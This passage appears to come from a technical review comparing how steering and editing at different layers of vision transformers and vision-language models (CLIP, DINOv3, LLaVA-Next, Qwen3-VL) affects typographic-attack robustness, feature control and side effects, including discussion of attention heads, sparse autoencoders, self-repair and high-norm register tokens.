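With depth and the number of heads held constant, the choice of heads changes the average result by 14 to 24 points. On ordinary images, random sets lowered the result by 3.9 to 11.6 points on average, compared with 0.3 to 3.3 for the low-clarity heads. The best random sets come close to the low-clarity heads in some models, partly because a random draw can include real text heads and partly because picking the best of 20 after testing favors the random sets.

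The low-clarity heads beat Dyslexify in the three largest models but not in the two smaller ones. Liu and colleagues argue that attention weights become a noisier guide as models get deeper. Their own method lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 3.3 points in bigG. The paper's summary gives a loss of up to 1%, which is true of the average over the five models. Suppressing a head only on images where its output was unusually large reduced the loss in bigG to 0.4 points, but made the model somewhat less robust on the other benchmarks.

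In the base model, Dyslexify's highest-scoring head is in the seventh block, well before the two blocks that Liu and colleagues edited, yet the two defences work about equally well. The later heads among Dyslexify's eight may produce most of its effect. It's also possible that the middle-layer head brings in text early, but heads in the last blocks write the word into the CLS token again and determine the answer. Huang and Chang suggested something similar for their counting model, in which replacing the CLS token changed the count only in layers near the end.

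The name "text head" is slightly too specific. In the base model, scrambled letters gave almost the same ranking of heads by text attribution as real words (a rank correlation of 0.98), so these heads seem to respond to the look of writing rather than to legible words. Solid and blank borders also predicted the effect of suppressing each head nearly as well as real text did. In model H the borders didn't, so text heads there are more clearly distinct from heads that respond to borders in general.

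### Editing connections between components

Żukowska and colleagues looked for connections instead of heads. In their method, a connection is the contribution that one attention head or feed-forward network sends through the residual stream to a later component. A circuit is a set of connections, and it is faithful if the model behaves almost the same when only those connections carry the relevant information.

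To find a circuit for a typographic attack, they applied activation patching to one connection at a time, replacing its contribution on an image with text with its contribution on the same image without the text. They left the connection out of the circuit if this hardly changed the logit of the class named in the text. They did this for 13 of the words that worked well as attacks.

For steering, they estimated a text direction for each sending component by averaging the difference between its normalized outputs with and without text, separately at every token position. If $h_p$ is the component's output at position $p$ and $v_p$ is the text direction there, the edit is

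$$h_p' = h_p - \alpha\,\max(0, c_p)\,v_p, \qquad c_p = \frac{h_p \cdot v_p}{\lVert v_p \rVert^2}$$

The edit changes only outputs that point towards text, and $\alpha$ sets its strength. Unlike the edit to the heads in Dyslexify, it also changes what the patch tokens receive.

| Text added as | Attack success, before and after | Accuracy on attacked images | Accuracy on ordinary images |
|---|---|---|---|
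| One large word | 39.1% → 2.8% | 34.7% → 50.0% | 57.0% → 55.8% |
| Many small words | 39.4% → 1.6% | 34.7% → 49.1% | 57.1% → 55.7% |
| Words around the border | 39.5% → 3.1% | 34.4% → 45.0% | 57.1% → 49.9% |

The table uses the strength at which attack success had dropped by about 90%, so the drop itself is not very informative. The more useful result is the accompanying loss in performance, which is just over one point for text on the image itself and about seven points for text around the border. The border circuits are therefore much less selective.

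Steering also worked when Żukowska and colleagues included only connections that end in early layers. They conclude that information about the text already follows identifiable paths in those layers. Random circuits of the same size didn't show this pattern, so the effect depends on which connections are chosen.

The early-layer result may not extend to unfamiliar text. The direction comes from a known attack, with a separate vector for each position in the image, so subtracting it at an early layer could be close to subtracting the typical appearance of that word from the picture. Dyslexify was tested on a harder case, since it selected heads using printed class names and then worked on photographs of handwritten notes.

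The circuits aren't unique either. When the researchers searched for the circuit of an ordinary ImageNet class several times with different images, pairs of the resulting circuits shared 60% to 80% of their combined connections. They interpret this as redundancy in the model, where several overlapping sets of connections can do the same job. A connection's absence from one circuit is therefore weak evidence that it plays no part.

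### Comparing the depths

The methods agree on depth only if we compare edits to the same tokens. The probes and the attention scores both indicate that text is transferred to the CLS token in the second half of the network. Żukowska and colleagues could intervene earlier because they also edited patch tokens, which contain the letters from the beginning. Joseph and colleagues could intervene after the last block because text and object remain partly separable in the final CLS token. Text can therefore be weakened before, during or after its transfer, and none of these results identifies a single best layer.

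To rank layers fairly, a study would need to make the same kind of edit at each depth and choose the components equally carefully. Żukowska and colleagues come closest, but they varied the last layer that a circuit could reach, so their deeper edits also include earlier layers. Of the other defences, Dyslexify selected heads from all layers together, and the rest searched a restricted range of depths.

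The evidence for choosing components carefully is stronger. In the base model, suppressing a typical random set of late heads strengthened the attack, while suppressing the same number of selected heads in the same layers removed most of its effect. Someone who edited random heads in these layers would have wrongly concluded that text can't be separated from objects there. A failed edit is therefore weak evidence about a layer unless the components were well chosen. This doesn't prove that components matter more than depth, because the random sets came only from late layers.

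A defence's usefulness also depends on which tokens it protects. Hufe and colleagues note that their edit protects only the CLS token, while systems such as LLaVA also use the patch tokens. Those tokens still encode the written word, so an attacked image could mislead the larger system even when CLIP classifies it correctly.

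## Steering judged by generated text and images

A classification score reveals only the side effects that have labels. Suppose an edit removes the writing from a picture of a mug and also turns the kitchen behind it into a garden. CLIP may still classify the picture as "mug", so the edit appears to have no side effects, whereas a written description or a reconstructed picture would probably show the garden. These outputs are harder to score than a class label, and they come from larger systems in which "layer" can mean two different things.

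In LLaVA, a small network called the projector converts CLIP's patch tokens into vectors of the width that the language model uses. The language model then processes these image tokens together with the words of the question. The image tokens have usually been through 23 encoder blocks already, so by the end of language-model layer 3 they have passed through 26 layers. Even an edit in an early language-model layer therefore comes late in the processing of the image.

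### From edited patch tokens to a picture

Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, steered features inside large DINOv3 and SigLIP 2 image encoders, which have 24 blocks. They trained an SAE on the patch tokens after block 23. In each experiment, they changed those tokens, ran block 24, and passed the final patch tokens to a decoder, a separate network that rebuilds an image from them. They then put the new image through the unedited encoder and measured the features again. A steered feature is strong at the edited layer by construction, but if it is still stronger after re-encoding, the image itself must have changed in a way that activates it.

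To change a single patch feature, they multiplied its strength by a factor between 0, which removes the feature, and 4, and kept the SAE's error term. They edited only the patches where the feature is strongest, using the fewest patches that account for 80% of its total activation, with a minimum of four.

Generated images can show which property a feature represents when several properties usually occur together. The photographs that most activated one bird feature showed pale tail feathers, but the feature could also have represented the tail's pose or a bird in flight. Strengthening the feature turned the tail a brighter white in the generated image, which suggests the feature represents colour.

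To test this more widely, Gu and colleagues showed GPT-5.6-Terra, a commercial model, images with high and low activation of a feature and asked which of two new images activated it more. With these examples alone, the model chose correctly 73.0% of the time for DINOv3 features on one set of bird photographs. Adding pictures in which the feature was weaker or stronger raised this to 74.8%. The added pictures improved accuracy in seven of eight combinations of dataset and encoder, but never by more than 1.8 percentage points.

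Control over single patch features was unreliable. After the round trip, the feature had moved in the intended direction in only 64.4% of cases, compared with about 50% expected by chance. Gu and colleagues attribute such failures to the limits of both the SAEs and the decoder.

### Steering a CLS feature through the patches

The decoder takes only patch tokens, so changing the CLS token would leave the picture as it was. To steer a feature of the final CLS token, Gu and colleagues worked backwards to the patches after block 23. They computed the gradient $g_p$, which gives the change in the token of each patch $p$ that would raise the CLS feature fastest, and compared it with the direction $w_k$ of each patch feature $k$:

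$$q_{p,k} = g_p \cdot w_k, \qquad v_p = \sum_{k \in S_K} q_{p,k}\, w_k$$

The set $S_K$ contains the $K$ patch features with the largest total of $|z_{p,k}\, q_{p,k}|$, where $z_{p,k}$ is the strength of feature $k$ in patch $p$. A feature therefore has to be both active in the image and influential. When features didn't have to be active, 96% of the top 128 were inactive in the patches concerned, and steering became less stable at higher strengths. The final edit moves the patches along $v_p$ by a fraction $s$ of the combined length of all patch tokens.

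The study tested each of 128 DINOv3 CLS features on five bird photographs and compared this edit with one of equal size that follows the gradient directly.

| Direction of the edit | Size $s$ | Change in target before decoding | Change in target after re-encoding | Change in picture (mean squared error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.01 | 180.9 | 28.7 | 0.0046 |
| 256 patch features | 0.01 | 50.7 | 12.6 | 0.000039 |
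| Gradient | 0.03 | 342.5 | −18.5 | 0.055 |
| 256 patch features | 0.03 | 99.8 | 33.9 | 0.00033 |

The gradient method looks far more effective when the feature is measured inside the model, before decoding. But the larger gradient edit has the opposite of its intended effect in the decoded image, because the image collapses into severe colour shifts and artefacts. Measuring the feature only before decoding would therefore rank the two methods in the wrong order at that strength.

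The fairest comparison is between the smaller gradient edit (28.7) and the larger feature edit (33.9), because their effects after re-encoding are similar. The gradient edit changes the picture about 14 times as much. Some pixel change is intended, so this ratio doesn't measure only side effects, but such a large gap is hard to explain without them.

Gu and colleagues also measured selectivity, as the change in the target feature divided by the average change in the other CLS features:

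$$\frac{|\Delta y_c|}{\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq c} |\Delta y_j|}$$

A selectivity of 1 means that the target feature changed no more than the average feature. With more than 32 patch features, the edit was more selective than the gradient. Selectivity stayed close to 1 for a direction computed from the difference between high- and low-activation images. Large pushes reduced selectivity when they strengthened a feature but increased it when they weakened one.

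This score can hide a serious side effect because it averages over about 4,100 features. If one unrelated feature changed as much as the target and the rest didn't change, the selectivity would still be above 4,000. Reporting the largest unintended change alongside the average would solve this. The pictures may reveal such an effect, but Gu and colleagues discuss only examples of them.

Surprisingly, steering more patch features improved selectivity. In the paper's examples, the most influential patch feature always fired more strongly on the background than on the object, and steering it alone changed almost the whole picture. With small $K$, this feature dominates the edit, and adding others makes the result more specific. A property that is one feature in the CLS token can therefore correspond to dozens of patch features only one block earlier.

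### Steering the encoder or the language model

Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, leave the encoder alone and steer image tokens inside the language model. Their method, VISTA, uses SAEs that other researchers had already trained on text, so the features come with labels such as "cat". Image tokens normally fit these SAEs badly in the early layers. Kravets and colleagues therefore trained the projector with an extra penalty:

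$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} + \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{l \in M}\lVert \mathrm{SAE}_l(e^l) - e^l \rVert^2$$

The first term rewards correct answers and descriptions. The second term makes the image tokens $e^l$ at layer $l$ easy for the text SAE to reconstruct. $M$ is the set of the first five language-model layers. The encoder and the language model keep their original weights.

To remove a cat, the method subtracts 10 times the "cat" direction from the image tokens inside the cat's bounding box. To replace the cat, it adds 10 times the direction of another object. It makes the edit in the first three layers of Gemma models and the first two of a LLaMA model, which worked best in the paper's trials.

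The test used 100 photographs in which the object fills 2% to 30% of the image. Another language model compared the descriptions before and after steering and scored each edit 0 if it failed, 1 if it succeeded but the new description contained invented details, and 2 if it succeeded without them. A removal succeeds when the object's name is gone, and a replacement succeeds when the new name appears and the old one is gone. The table gives the number of images with each score, with Gemma 2 2B as the language model.

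| What they steered | Removal: 2 / 1 / 0 | Mean | Replacement: 2 / 1 / 0 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, VISTA, DINOv2 encoder | 47 / 49 / 4 | 1.43 | 59 / 28 / 13 | 1.46 |
| Language model, VISTA, CLIP encoder | 18 / 4 / 78 | 0.40 | 7 / 4 / 89 | 0.18 |
| Language model, no SAE penalty, DINOv2 encoder | 10 / 2 / 88 | 0.22 | 3 / 0 / 97 | 0.06 |
| CLIP encoder, VisionSAE, whole image | 11 / 84 / 5 | 1.06 | 8 / 49 / 43 | 0.65 |
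| CLIP encoder, VisionSAE, selected patches | 24 / 23 / 53 | 0.71 | 23 / 14 / 63 | 0.60 |
| CLIP encoder, PatchSAE, selected patches | 5 / 55 / 40 | 0.65 | 34 / 31 / 35 | 0.99 |

VisionSAE is the method of Pach and colleagues, and PatchSAE uses an SAE trained on CLIP's patch tokens. Kravets and colleagues report that VISTA's results, 1.43 and 1.46, improve on the best encoder results, 1.06 and 0.99, by 35% and 47%. They conclude that steering through the language model gives better control.

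The comparison doesn't support that conclusion, because the successful version of VISTA uses DINOv2 and all the encoder baselines use CLIP. When both use CLIP, steering the encoder works clearly better, scoring 1.06 against 0.40 on removal and 0.99 against 0.18 on replacement. Kravets and colleagues didn't test steering the DINOv2 encoder itself, which a fair comparison would need. They chose the best language-model layers for VISTA but don't report which encoder layer the baselines used, so a poor choice of layer could have weakened the baselines.

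With the same encoder and the same edit, removal scores 1.43 with the SAE penalty and 0.22 without it, so the location of the edit isn't enough. Most of VISTA's success therefore depends on how well the image tokens match the text directions and on the choice of encoder.

DINOv2 probably helps because its patch tokens represent what is in their own part of the image. Kravets and colleagues found that the token that most activated an object's feature lay inside that object's bounding box 93% of the time for DINOv2 and 20% of the time for CLIP. If CLIP spreads information about an object over tokens outside the box, editing the tokens inside it leaves much of that information unchanged. But the rate for CLIP rose to 64% with a larger Gemma model, so it depends on more than the encoder.

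The mean score also combines strength with selectivity. VisionSAE's 1.06 on removal comes mainly from 84 edits that removed the object but invented details. Restricting the edit to selected patches lowered the mean to 0.71 but raised the number of clean removals from 11 to 24. That is the most clean removals of any encoder method, though VISTA with DINOv2 has more, with 47.

The judge penalizes invented details but not missing ones, so a description that no longer mentions the couch can still get a clean score of 2. Removing an object cleanly is also harder than replacing it. When Kravets and colleagues removed a cat from a couch, the new description had a person sitting there in a white shirt and a red scarf. Subtracting "cat" provides no information about what an empty couch looks like, whereas adding "dog" gives the model something to describe.

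### Depth within the language model

In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) directly compared layers of the language model in LLaVA-Next, which connects a CLIP encoder to the 32-layer Vicuna 7B. For a pair of ImageNet classes, they averaged the image tokens for each class at one layer and took the difference as a steering vector. They added this vector to every image token at the same layer and asked the model questions about the picture. GPT-4o-mini rated how far the answer had moved toward the new class and whether the text was coherent, and its ratings correlated strongly with those of human raters.

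Steering worked best in the early to middle layers, and pushes of the same size had less effect in deeper layers. As in the CLIP tests, some of this decline may reflect differences in the length of token vectors between layers.

The descriptions show side effects growing with steering strength. In one example, the original picture shows a chicken standing on fallen leaves, and the target is "pizza". At moderate strength, the description is of a roast chicken on a bed of dried leaves or herbs. At higher strength, it is of a pizza on a wooden table, and the leaves are gone. Rajaram and colleagues rated only movement toward the target and the coherence of the text, so their scores don't measure how much of the original scene remains.

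They suggest that depth matters because the later layers make little use of the image tokens. To test this, they set all image tokens to zero at one layer at a time. This ruined the descriptions in early layers, but after layer 12 it made almost no difference to their coherence. Coherence is a weak test, because a fluent description of the wrong picture would pass. The result would be more convincing if they had also checked the descriptions' accuracy. Still, it fits the earlier finding that replacing image tokens in the last layers of a language model doesn't change its answers to counting questions.

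### Steering emotions at two-thirds depth

Image tokens can remain useful for steering well beyond the first third of the language model. Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, steered three newer systems at about two-thirds of their depth, which is layer 24 of 36 in Qwen3-VL. They computed a direction $v_e$ for each of six emotions and added it to every image token $h_t$:

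$$h_t \leftarrow h_t + s\,\bar\rho_\ell\, v_e$$

Here $\bar\rho_\ell$ is the average length of a token's vector at layer $\ell$. With their usual $s = 0.5$, the push is half as long as an average token's vector. They showed each system photographs of faces, asked how the person feels, and measured the probability that each emotion word would come next.

In Qwen3-VL, steering raised the log-probability of the chosen emotion by 4.96 on average and lowered that of the other five by 1.43. If the logarithms are natural, the chosen emotion typically became about 140 times as probable. The drop in the other five is weaker evidence of selectivity than it seems, because raising one word's probability always takes probability from others. Random directions of the same length had almost no effect, so the result doesn't come just from disturbing the tokens.

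A separate test checked whether steering emotion also changed the predicted gender, which it should leave alone. Steering changed the predicted emotion for 47% of the images on average and the predicted gender for 2%. This is good evidence that the edit is selective, although if a model assigns a very high probability to one gender, even a sizeable shift might not change its prediction. Steering toward anger or fear also made Qwen3-VL more likely to choose "dangerous" over "safe". Depending on the purpose of the edit, this could count as a side effect or as part of looking angry.

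These results seem to conflict with those of Rajaram and colleagues, since layer 24 of 36 is much deeper than layer 12 of 32. Differences between the systems or the tasks could explain this, because naming an emotion takes one word and describing a scene takes many. Another likely reason is that Xing and colleagues scaled the strength of steering at each layer to the length of the token vectors there.

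The two studies also had different results when steering with directions computed from text. Rajaram and colleagues found that directions computed from class names steered LLaVA-Next no better than random ones. In the emotion experiments, directions computed from written stories steered the interpretation of faces about as well as directions from images, even though the cosine similarity between the text and image directions was only 0.15 to 0.31.

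Depth may be part of the explanation. In LLaVA-Next, human raters more often found that features from later layers had matching meanings in text and images. Kravets and colleagues similarly found that, without their extra penalty, image tokens fitted the text SAEs only in the final layers of Gemma, but in no layer of LLaMA. Directions from text may therefore suit deeper layers, while image tokens have more influence in earlier ones. No experiment here varies both factors in the same system, so this remains a guess.

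### How much of the encoder each edit passes through

None of these experiments makes a known edit in the early or middle layers of the vision transformer. The table shows how much computation remains after each edit and includes Kulkarni and colleagues' LLaVA test for comparison.

| Edit | Encoder blocks after the edit | Language-model layers after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues, patch tokens | 1 of 24 | no language model |
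| Kulkarni and colleagues, patch tokens for LLaVA | none before LLaVA receives them | all |
| Kravets and colleagues, VISTA with Gemma 2 2B | none | 23 of 26 |
| Rajaram and colleagues, LLaVA-Next | none | varies |
| Xing and colleagues, Qwen3-VL | none | about 12 of 36 |

The finding that early layers are best for steering LLaVA-Next is therefore not evidence that early layers are best for steering the vision transformer. These results would look the same whether colour were easiest to change after block 5 of the encoder or after block 20.

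An encoder edit can affect LLaVA's description only if it reaches the patch tokens, because LLaVA doesn't use the CLS token. The edit is then present from the first layer of the language model onward, including the early layers, where image tokens seem to have the most influence. This is true whichever encoder block the edit starts in, so the layers of the language model are no reason to prefer a late encoder block to an early one.

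At $s = 0.01$ in Gu and colleagues' experiment, block 24 alone made an edit to the patch tokens about 30 times as large when the edit followed the gradient, but only 3 times as large when the edit followed 256 patch features. An edit after block 5 would pass through 19 blocks, so its final size could depend even more on its direction.

Their method could measure this without a new decoder, because the decoder always receives the patch tokens after the last block. Researchers would need an SAE for each layer they tested. They could then adjust the steering strength at each layer until the target feature changed by the same amount after re-encoding, and compare how much else in the picture changed.

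## Why early, middle and late layers respond differently

An early edit passes through many more blocks than a late one, and at least five explanations could account for how those blocks affect it. These explanations are easier to compare if we first work out what the blocks after an edit do to a small change.

### A small push through the remaining blocks

Let $x_k$ stand for all the token vectors after block $k$, stacked into one long list. In a base-size model with 16-pixel patches, that is 197 × 768 = 151,296 numbers. Each block adds something, $g_k$, to the list it receives:

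$$x_k = x_{k-1} + g_k(x_{k-1})$$

Suppose a researcher adds a small push $\delta$ after block $\ell$. The next block passes the push on unchanged, but its own addition also changes, by about $J_{\ell+1}\,\delta$. Here $J_k$ is the derivative of block $k$, a matrix that gives the change in each number of the block's addition per unit change in each number of its input. The same happens at every later block, so after the last block, $L$, the push has become

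$$\delta_L \approx (I + J_L)\,(I + J_{L-1}) \cdots (I + J_{\ell+1})\,\delta$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector as it is. After block 5 of 12, seven brackets remain, and multiplying them out gives $2^7 = 128$ terms. One of them is the original push, which arrives untouched. The other 127 pass through the computations of one or more later blocks.

A two-dimensional example shows what those terms can do. The first coordinate stands for "blond" and the second for "male". One later layer cancels 80% of any change in the first coordinate, and another leaks half of it into the second:

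$$I + J_{\text{cancel}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad I + J_{\text{leak}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The researcher pushes one unit of blond, (1, 0). The final effect depends on the order of the layers and on where the push enters:

| Place of the push | Leaking layer comes first | Cancelling layer comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Before both layers | (0.2, 0.5) | (0.2, 0.1) |
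| Between them | (0.2, 0) | (1, 0.5) |
| After both | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

If the leak comes first, a push at an early layer eventually changes "male" two and a half times as much as "blond", even though it initially changed only "blond".

The advantage of late edits in the last row depends on the researcher already knowing the pure blond direction. In practice, people usually estimate a direction from images. If one photograph has one unit more blond than another before both layers, and the leak comes first, the two photographs differ by (0.2, 0.5) afterwards. A direction estimated at that point is mostly "male", so pushing along it would mostly change the wrong property. A later edit passes through fewer layers that could alter it, but a direction estimated later includes any mixing that has already happened.

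The formula holds only for small pushes, and its derivatives differ from image to image and can be unreliable. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, the CLIP features selected as important using ordinary gradients recovered 52% of the class score. Pruning and rescaling some of the paths in the gradient calculation raised this to 82%. The product is therefore useful for thinking about depth, but it is a poor substitute for making the edit and measuring the result.

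### Overwriting and repair

Later blocks can undo an edit by subtracting it, as in the example, or by recomputing the property from tokens the edit didn't reach. In both cases, an early edit should usually fade more because more blocks follow it. In Sanghavi's patching experiment, edits at layer 1 also faded faster per block than edits at layer 8.

Two studies of CLIP measure how much each layer contributes directly and how much it contributes through later layers. In the first, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, wrote the image embedding $e$ as a sum:

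$$e = P z_0 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} P a_l + \sum_{l=1}^{L} P m_l$$

Here $z_0$ is the starting value of the CLS token, $a_l$ and $m_l$ are what the attention and feed-forward steps of block $l$ add to it, and $P$ is the final linear map. They replaced some of these terms with their averages over many images, without letting later layers respond. This isolates the direct effect, which corresponds to the identity term in the product above.

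Averaging the terms of every feed-forward network lowered ImageNet accuracy by only 1 to 3 points in three OpenCLIP models. Averaging all the attention terms except the last four also made little difference, but averaging those four as well reduced accuracy drastically.

Early layers still matter because later layers compute on their outputs, but those outputs seem to contribute little to the classification directly. Steering a natural early feature therefore depends mostly on the terms that contain $J$, which are the terms where cancelling and leaking occur.

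Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, then studied one kind of indirect effect, which they call the second-order effect. A neuron in a feed-forward network writes to the tokens, and later attention steps carry this to the CLS token, which passes it directly to the output. In a base-size CLIP model with 32-pixel patches, replacing a whole layer's second-order effects with their average did the most damage at layers 8 to 10. These are probably blocks 9 to 11, since the 2023 study numbers layers from zero. In a larger model, the damage was smaller and spread more evenly across layers.

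At layer 9, Gandelsman and colleagues compared two interventions. Averaging only the neurons' second-order effects left accuracy at 29.6%, while averaging the neurons' activations and letting the rest of the model respond left it at 52.3%. The second intervention removes more but does less harm, so the later layers must make up for part of the loss. The researchers call this self-repair and note that many neurons encode the same concept.

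Later layers also make a neuron's effect less uniform. A single direction in the embedding space explained 48% of the variance in second-order effects, compared with 11% of the variance in the effects of the complete intervention, where the whole model responds. With the complete intervention, changing the same neuron moves the output in directions that vary much more between images, which is a problem for anyone who wants an edit to have one predictable effect.

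Overwriting can't be the whole explanation, because Lepori and colleagues' shape and colour swaps worked only in early layers. Those swaps may have survived because they changed every token of the object. If a later layer recomputes the colour from tokens that all carry the new colour, it will reproduce the edit. Recomputation should therefore weaken edits that miss some copies of a property much more than edits that reach all of them.

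### From patches to the CLS token

A layer may also look bad for steering because the researcher edited the wrong tokens. The formula for the second-order effect shows why the choice of token matters. If we leave out layer normalisation, a neuron's second-order effect is

$$\phi = \sum_{l',\,h,\,i} p_i \; a_i^{l',h} \; P\, W^{l',h}\, w$$

where $p_i$ is the neuron's activation at token $i$, $w$ is the vector the neuron writes, $a_i^{l',h}$ is the share of attention that the CLS token gives to token $i$ in head $h$ of a later layer $l'$, and $W^{l',h}$ is that head's fixed linear map. A change in one patch counts only in proportion to the attention it receives. If a head gives the patch 1% of its attention, the head passes on 1% of what it would pass on with full attention.

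After block 3, nine attention steps remain that can pass a change in a patch token to the CLS token, but after block 11 only one remains. Patch edits should therefore become weaker with depth and CLS edits stronger, and Huang and Chang found this crossover in their counting model. Information about written text also appears late in CLIP's CLS token, which fits the same pattern. An experiment that edits all the tokens at once would hide the crossover, because the growing effect of the CLS edit would offset the shrinking effect of the patch edits.

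The transfer can keep some properties separate. In the 2023 study, Gandelsman and colleagues labelled each late attention head by searching a pool of text descriptions for the one that explained the most variance in the head's output, then removing that component and repeating the search many times. Some heads dealt mainly with one type of property. In the second-to-last layer of a 24-block model, the top descriptions for four heads were about colours, shapes, letters and kinds of places, respectively.

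This makes it possible to edit late layers selectively. Gandelsman and colleagues raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 48% to 73% by removing heads linked to the misleading cue. The result can't be compared directly with the much smaller gains from removing SAE features after the last block, because the models started from different accuracies. But it shows that information about backgrounds and birds can be separated as it moves into the CLS token, even in layers where other methods had little success.

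### From local to global attention

In early layers, a token's vector mostly describes its own part of the image. In later layers, attention reaches further and the vector describes more of the token's surroundings, so it becomes harder to confine a change to one object. Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured this reach as the average distance between a token and the tokens it attends to, weighted by attention. The distance grows with depth, although some heads attend to most of the image even in the lowest layers.

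*Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2021) found the same pattern, with both local and global heads in the lowest layers and only global heads in the higher ones. The local heads depended on the amount of training data, and the lower layers of models trained only on ImageNet did not learn to attend locally. This is consistent with what Lepori and colleagues later suspected, that their two stages need a large amount of pretraining data. In a model trained on little data, editing an early layer may therefore change tokens that already contain information from the whole image.

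Wider attention could cause an edit to fail in two ways. Content from other tokens may mix into the object's tokens, so that editing them changes several things at once. Or other tokens may already have copied the object's properties, so that the edit comes too late and changes nothing. Lepori and colleagues' simpler task helps to distinguish these two failures, because an edit that ruins the object scores about 50% on it and an edit with no effect scores 0%. Where CLIP scores below 50%, the better explanation is therefore that the edit came too late, and colour and shape may still be separate in the object's tokens.

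It is less clear where the copied information goes. After layer 6, almost all attention from object tokens to other tokens goes to a set of background patches. Lepori and colleagues suggest that the model may have moved its processing there. If so, an experiment that edits only the object's patches would miss much of the relevant information.

Attention reaches across more of the image in later layers, but this doesn't clearly support the idea that diffuse features separate earlier than localised ones. The term "background" covers both textures and whole scenes, which may be easiest to edit at different layers. The texture of water shows in a single patch, which would make it easy to edit early, but recognising a whole scene as a lake requires information from many patches, which would favour a later layer.

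### What the training objective keeps

The last layers prepare the output that is scored during training, and they may lose properties that don't improve the score. *Teaching Matters* (2022) compared layers on several tasks. The table shows which layer performed best at classifying images, following an object through a video, and matching parts of similar objects, such as the beaks of two birds.

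| Model | Number of blocks | Classifying images | Following objects | Matching parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, base-size, 16-pixel patches | 12 | 12 | 8 | 9 |
| Supervised, large, 16-pixel patches | 24 | 24 | 13 | 17 |
| CLIP, base-size, 32-pixel patches | 12 | 12 | 9 | 8 |

Performance on tasks that depend on local details peaks between 54% and 75% of the way through the network. Sanghavi's probes for boundaries and distance also did worse after the last block.

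However, some patch information may be lost without being actively removed. The output of these models depends only on the CLS token, so training doesn't reward the last block for keeping the patches informative. A sharp drop at block 12 is therefore weak evidence that the model discards a property. A decline that starts at block 9 or 10 is stronger evidence, since later blocks can still use those patches.

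DINOv2, by comparison, is also trained with a loss on the patch tokens, which requires it to predict the content of hidden patches. In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) trained linear classifiers to predict each patch's position from the final tokens. For ordinary tokens, accuracy was 28% in a small DINOv2 model and 45% in the largest, compared with about 7% in a supervised model and an OpenCLIP model. The DINOv2 models did better even though their images had more patches, and so more possible positions. Baxevanakis and colleagues attribute this to the patch loss, but the models also differ in their training data.

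The type of training affects earlier layers as well as the last one. In *What Do Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Learn?*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2023) compared contrastive learning with training a model to fill in hidden patches. They found that contrastive learning matters most in the later layers, where it produces long-range attention and representations that depend more on shape. Filling in patches mainly affects the early layers and leads to more reliance on texture.

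Contrastive learning also made attention almost the same for every token and head. If all tokens attend to the same places, they receive similar information, so a change at one of those places would reach the whole image. That would make it harder to edit a single object's tokens in the late layers of such a model, though Park and colleagues didn't test steering.

If late layers keep what the objective rewards, the best layer for a property should depend on whether the model's output relies on that property. Captions often mention colours, places and written words, so CLIP's objective favours keeping this information through the last layers. The specialised heads in those layers and the separable text in the final CLS token support this. A model trained only to name the main object is less likely to keep the colour of a person's hair. Specialisation in late layers therefore suggests that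 steering there will work poorly for some properties in some models, but not in general.

### Activation size and register tokens

A push of fixed size isn't equally large everywhere. Layer normalisation rescales a token $x$ as

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \gamma\,\frac{x - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \varepsilon}} + \beta$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the token's numbers, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned vectors, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant. A token ten times as long has a $\sigma$ about ten times as large, so the same push changes the rescaled token only a tenth as much. For example, a push of 10 at right angles to a token of length 50 turns it by 11°. For a token of length 500, the angle is 1.1°.

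If token vectors grow longer with depth, a comparison at one fixed strength, such as the 150 that Joseph and colleagues used, will make early layers look more steerable even if all layers are equally so. Scaling each push to the average token length at the edited layer, as Xing and colleagues did, removes much of this bias but doesn't account for differences in length between tokens within a layer.

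Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found in *Vision Transformers Need Registers* that most patch tokens at the output of the largest DINOv2 model have norms between 0 and 100, but 2.4% have norms above 150. These outliers typically have about ten times the norm of the other tokens and begin to stand out around layer 15 of 40. They usually appear in uniform areas such as sky, where a patch looks much like its neighbours.

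The high-norm tokens contain little information about their own patch and a lot about the whole image. A linear classifier identified aircraft types with 17% accuracy from a single ordinary patch token, 79% from a single high-norm token and 87% from the CLS token. Darcet and colleagues conclude that the model reuses uninformative patches to store information about the whole image. They trained models with a few extra learned tokens, called registers, that don't correspond to any part of the image. The high-norm patch tokens disappeared in these models.

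Darcet and colleagues saw the outliers only in the three largest sizes of DINOv2, but they also found them in base-size OpenCLIP and supervised models. Baxevanakis and colleagues confirmed that small models can have them and found that a base-size OpenCLIP model was affected at least as much as a much larger one. They also note that a patch can receive unusually strong attention without having a long vector. The cause of the outliers is still unclear. *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) describes one proposal, that a few tokens absorb excess attention because each head's attention has to sum to one.

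*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, 2025) reports that the outlier tokens of a base-size OpenCLIP model appear in the middle of the network, after the feed-forward step of layer 6. Fewer than ten neurons seem to drive them. Jiang and colleagues could move the outliers to any position, including an extra token outside the image, by copying these neurons' highest activation to the chosen token and setting them to zero elsewhere. Moving the outliers to the extra token left zero-shot accuracy unchanged at 71.3%, but setting the neurons to zero everywhere reduced accuracy by about 20%, so the model needs outlier tokens somewhere.

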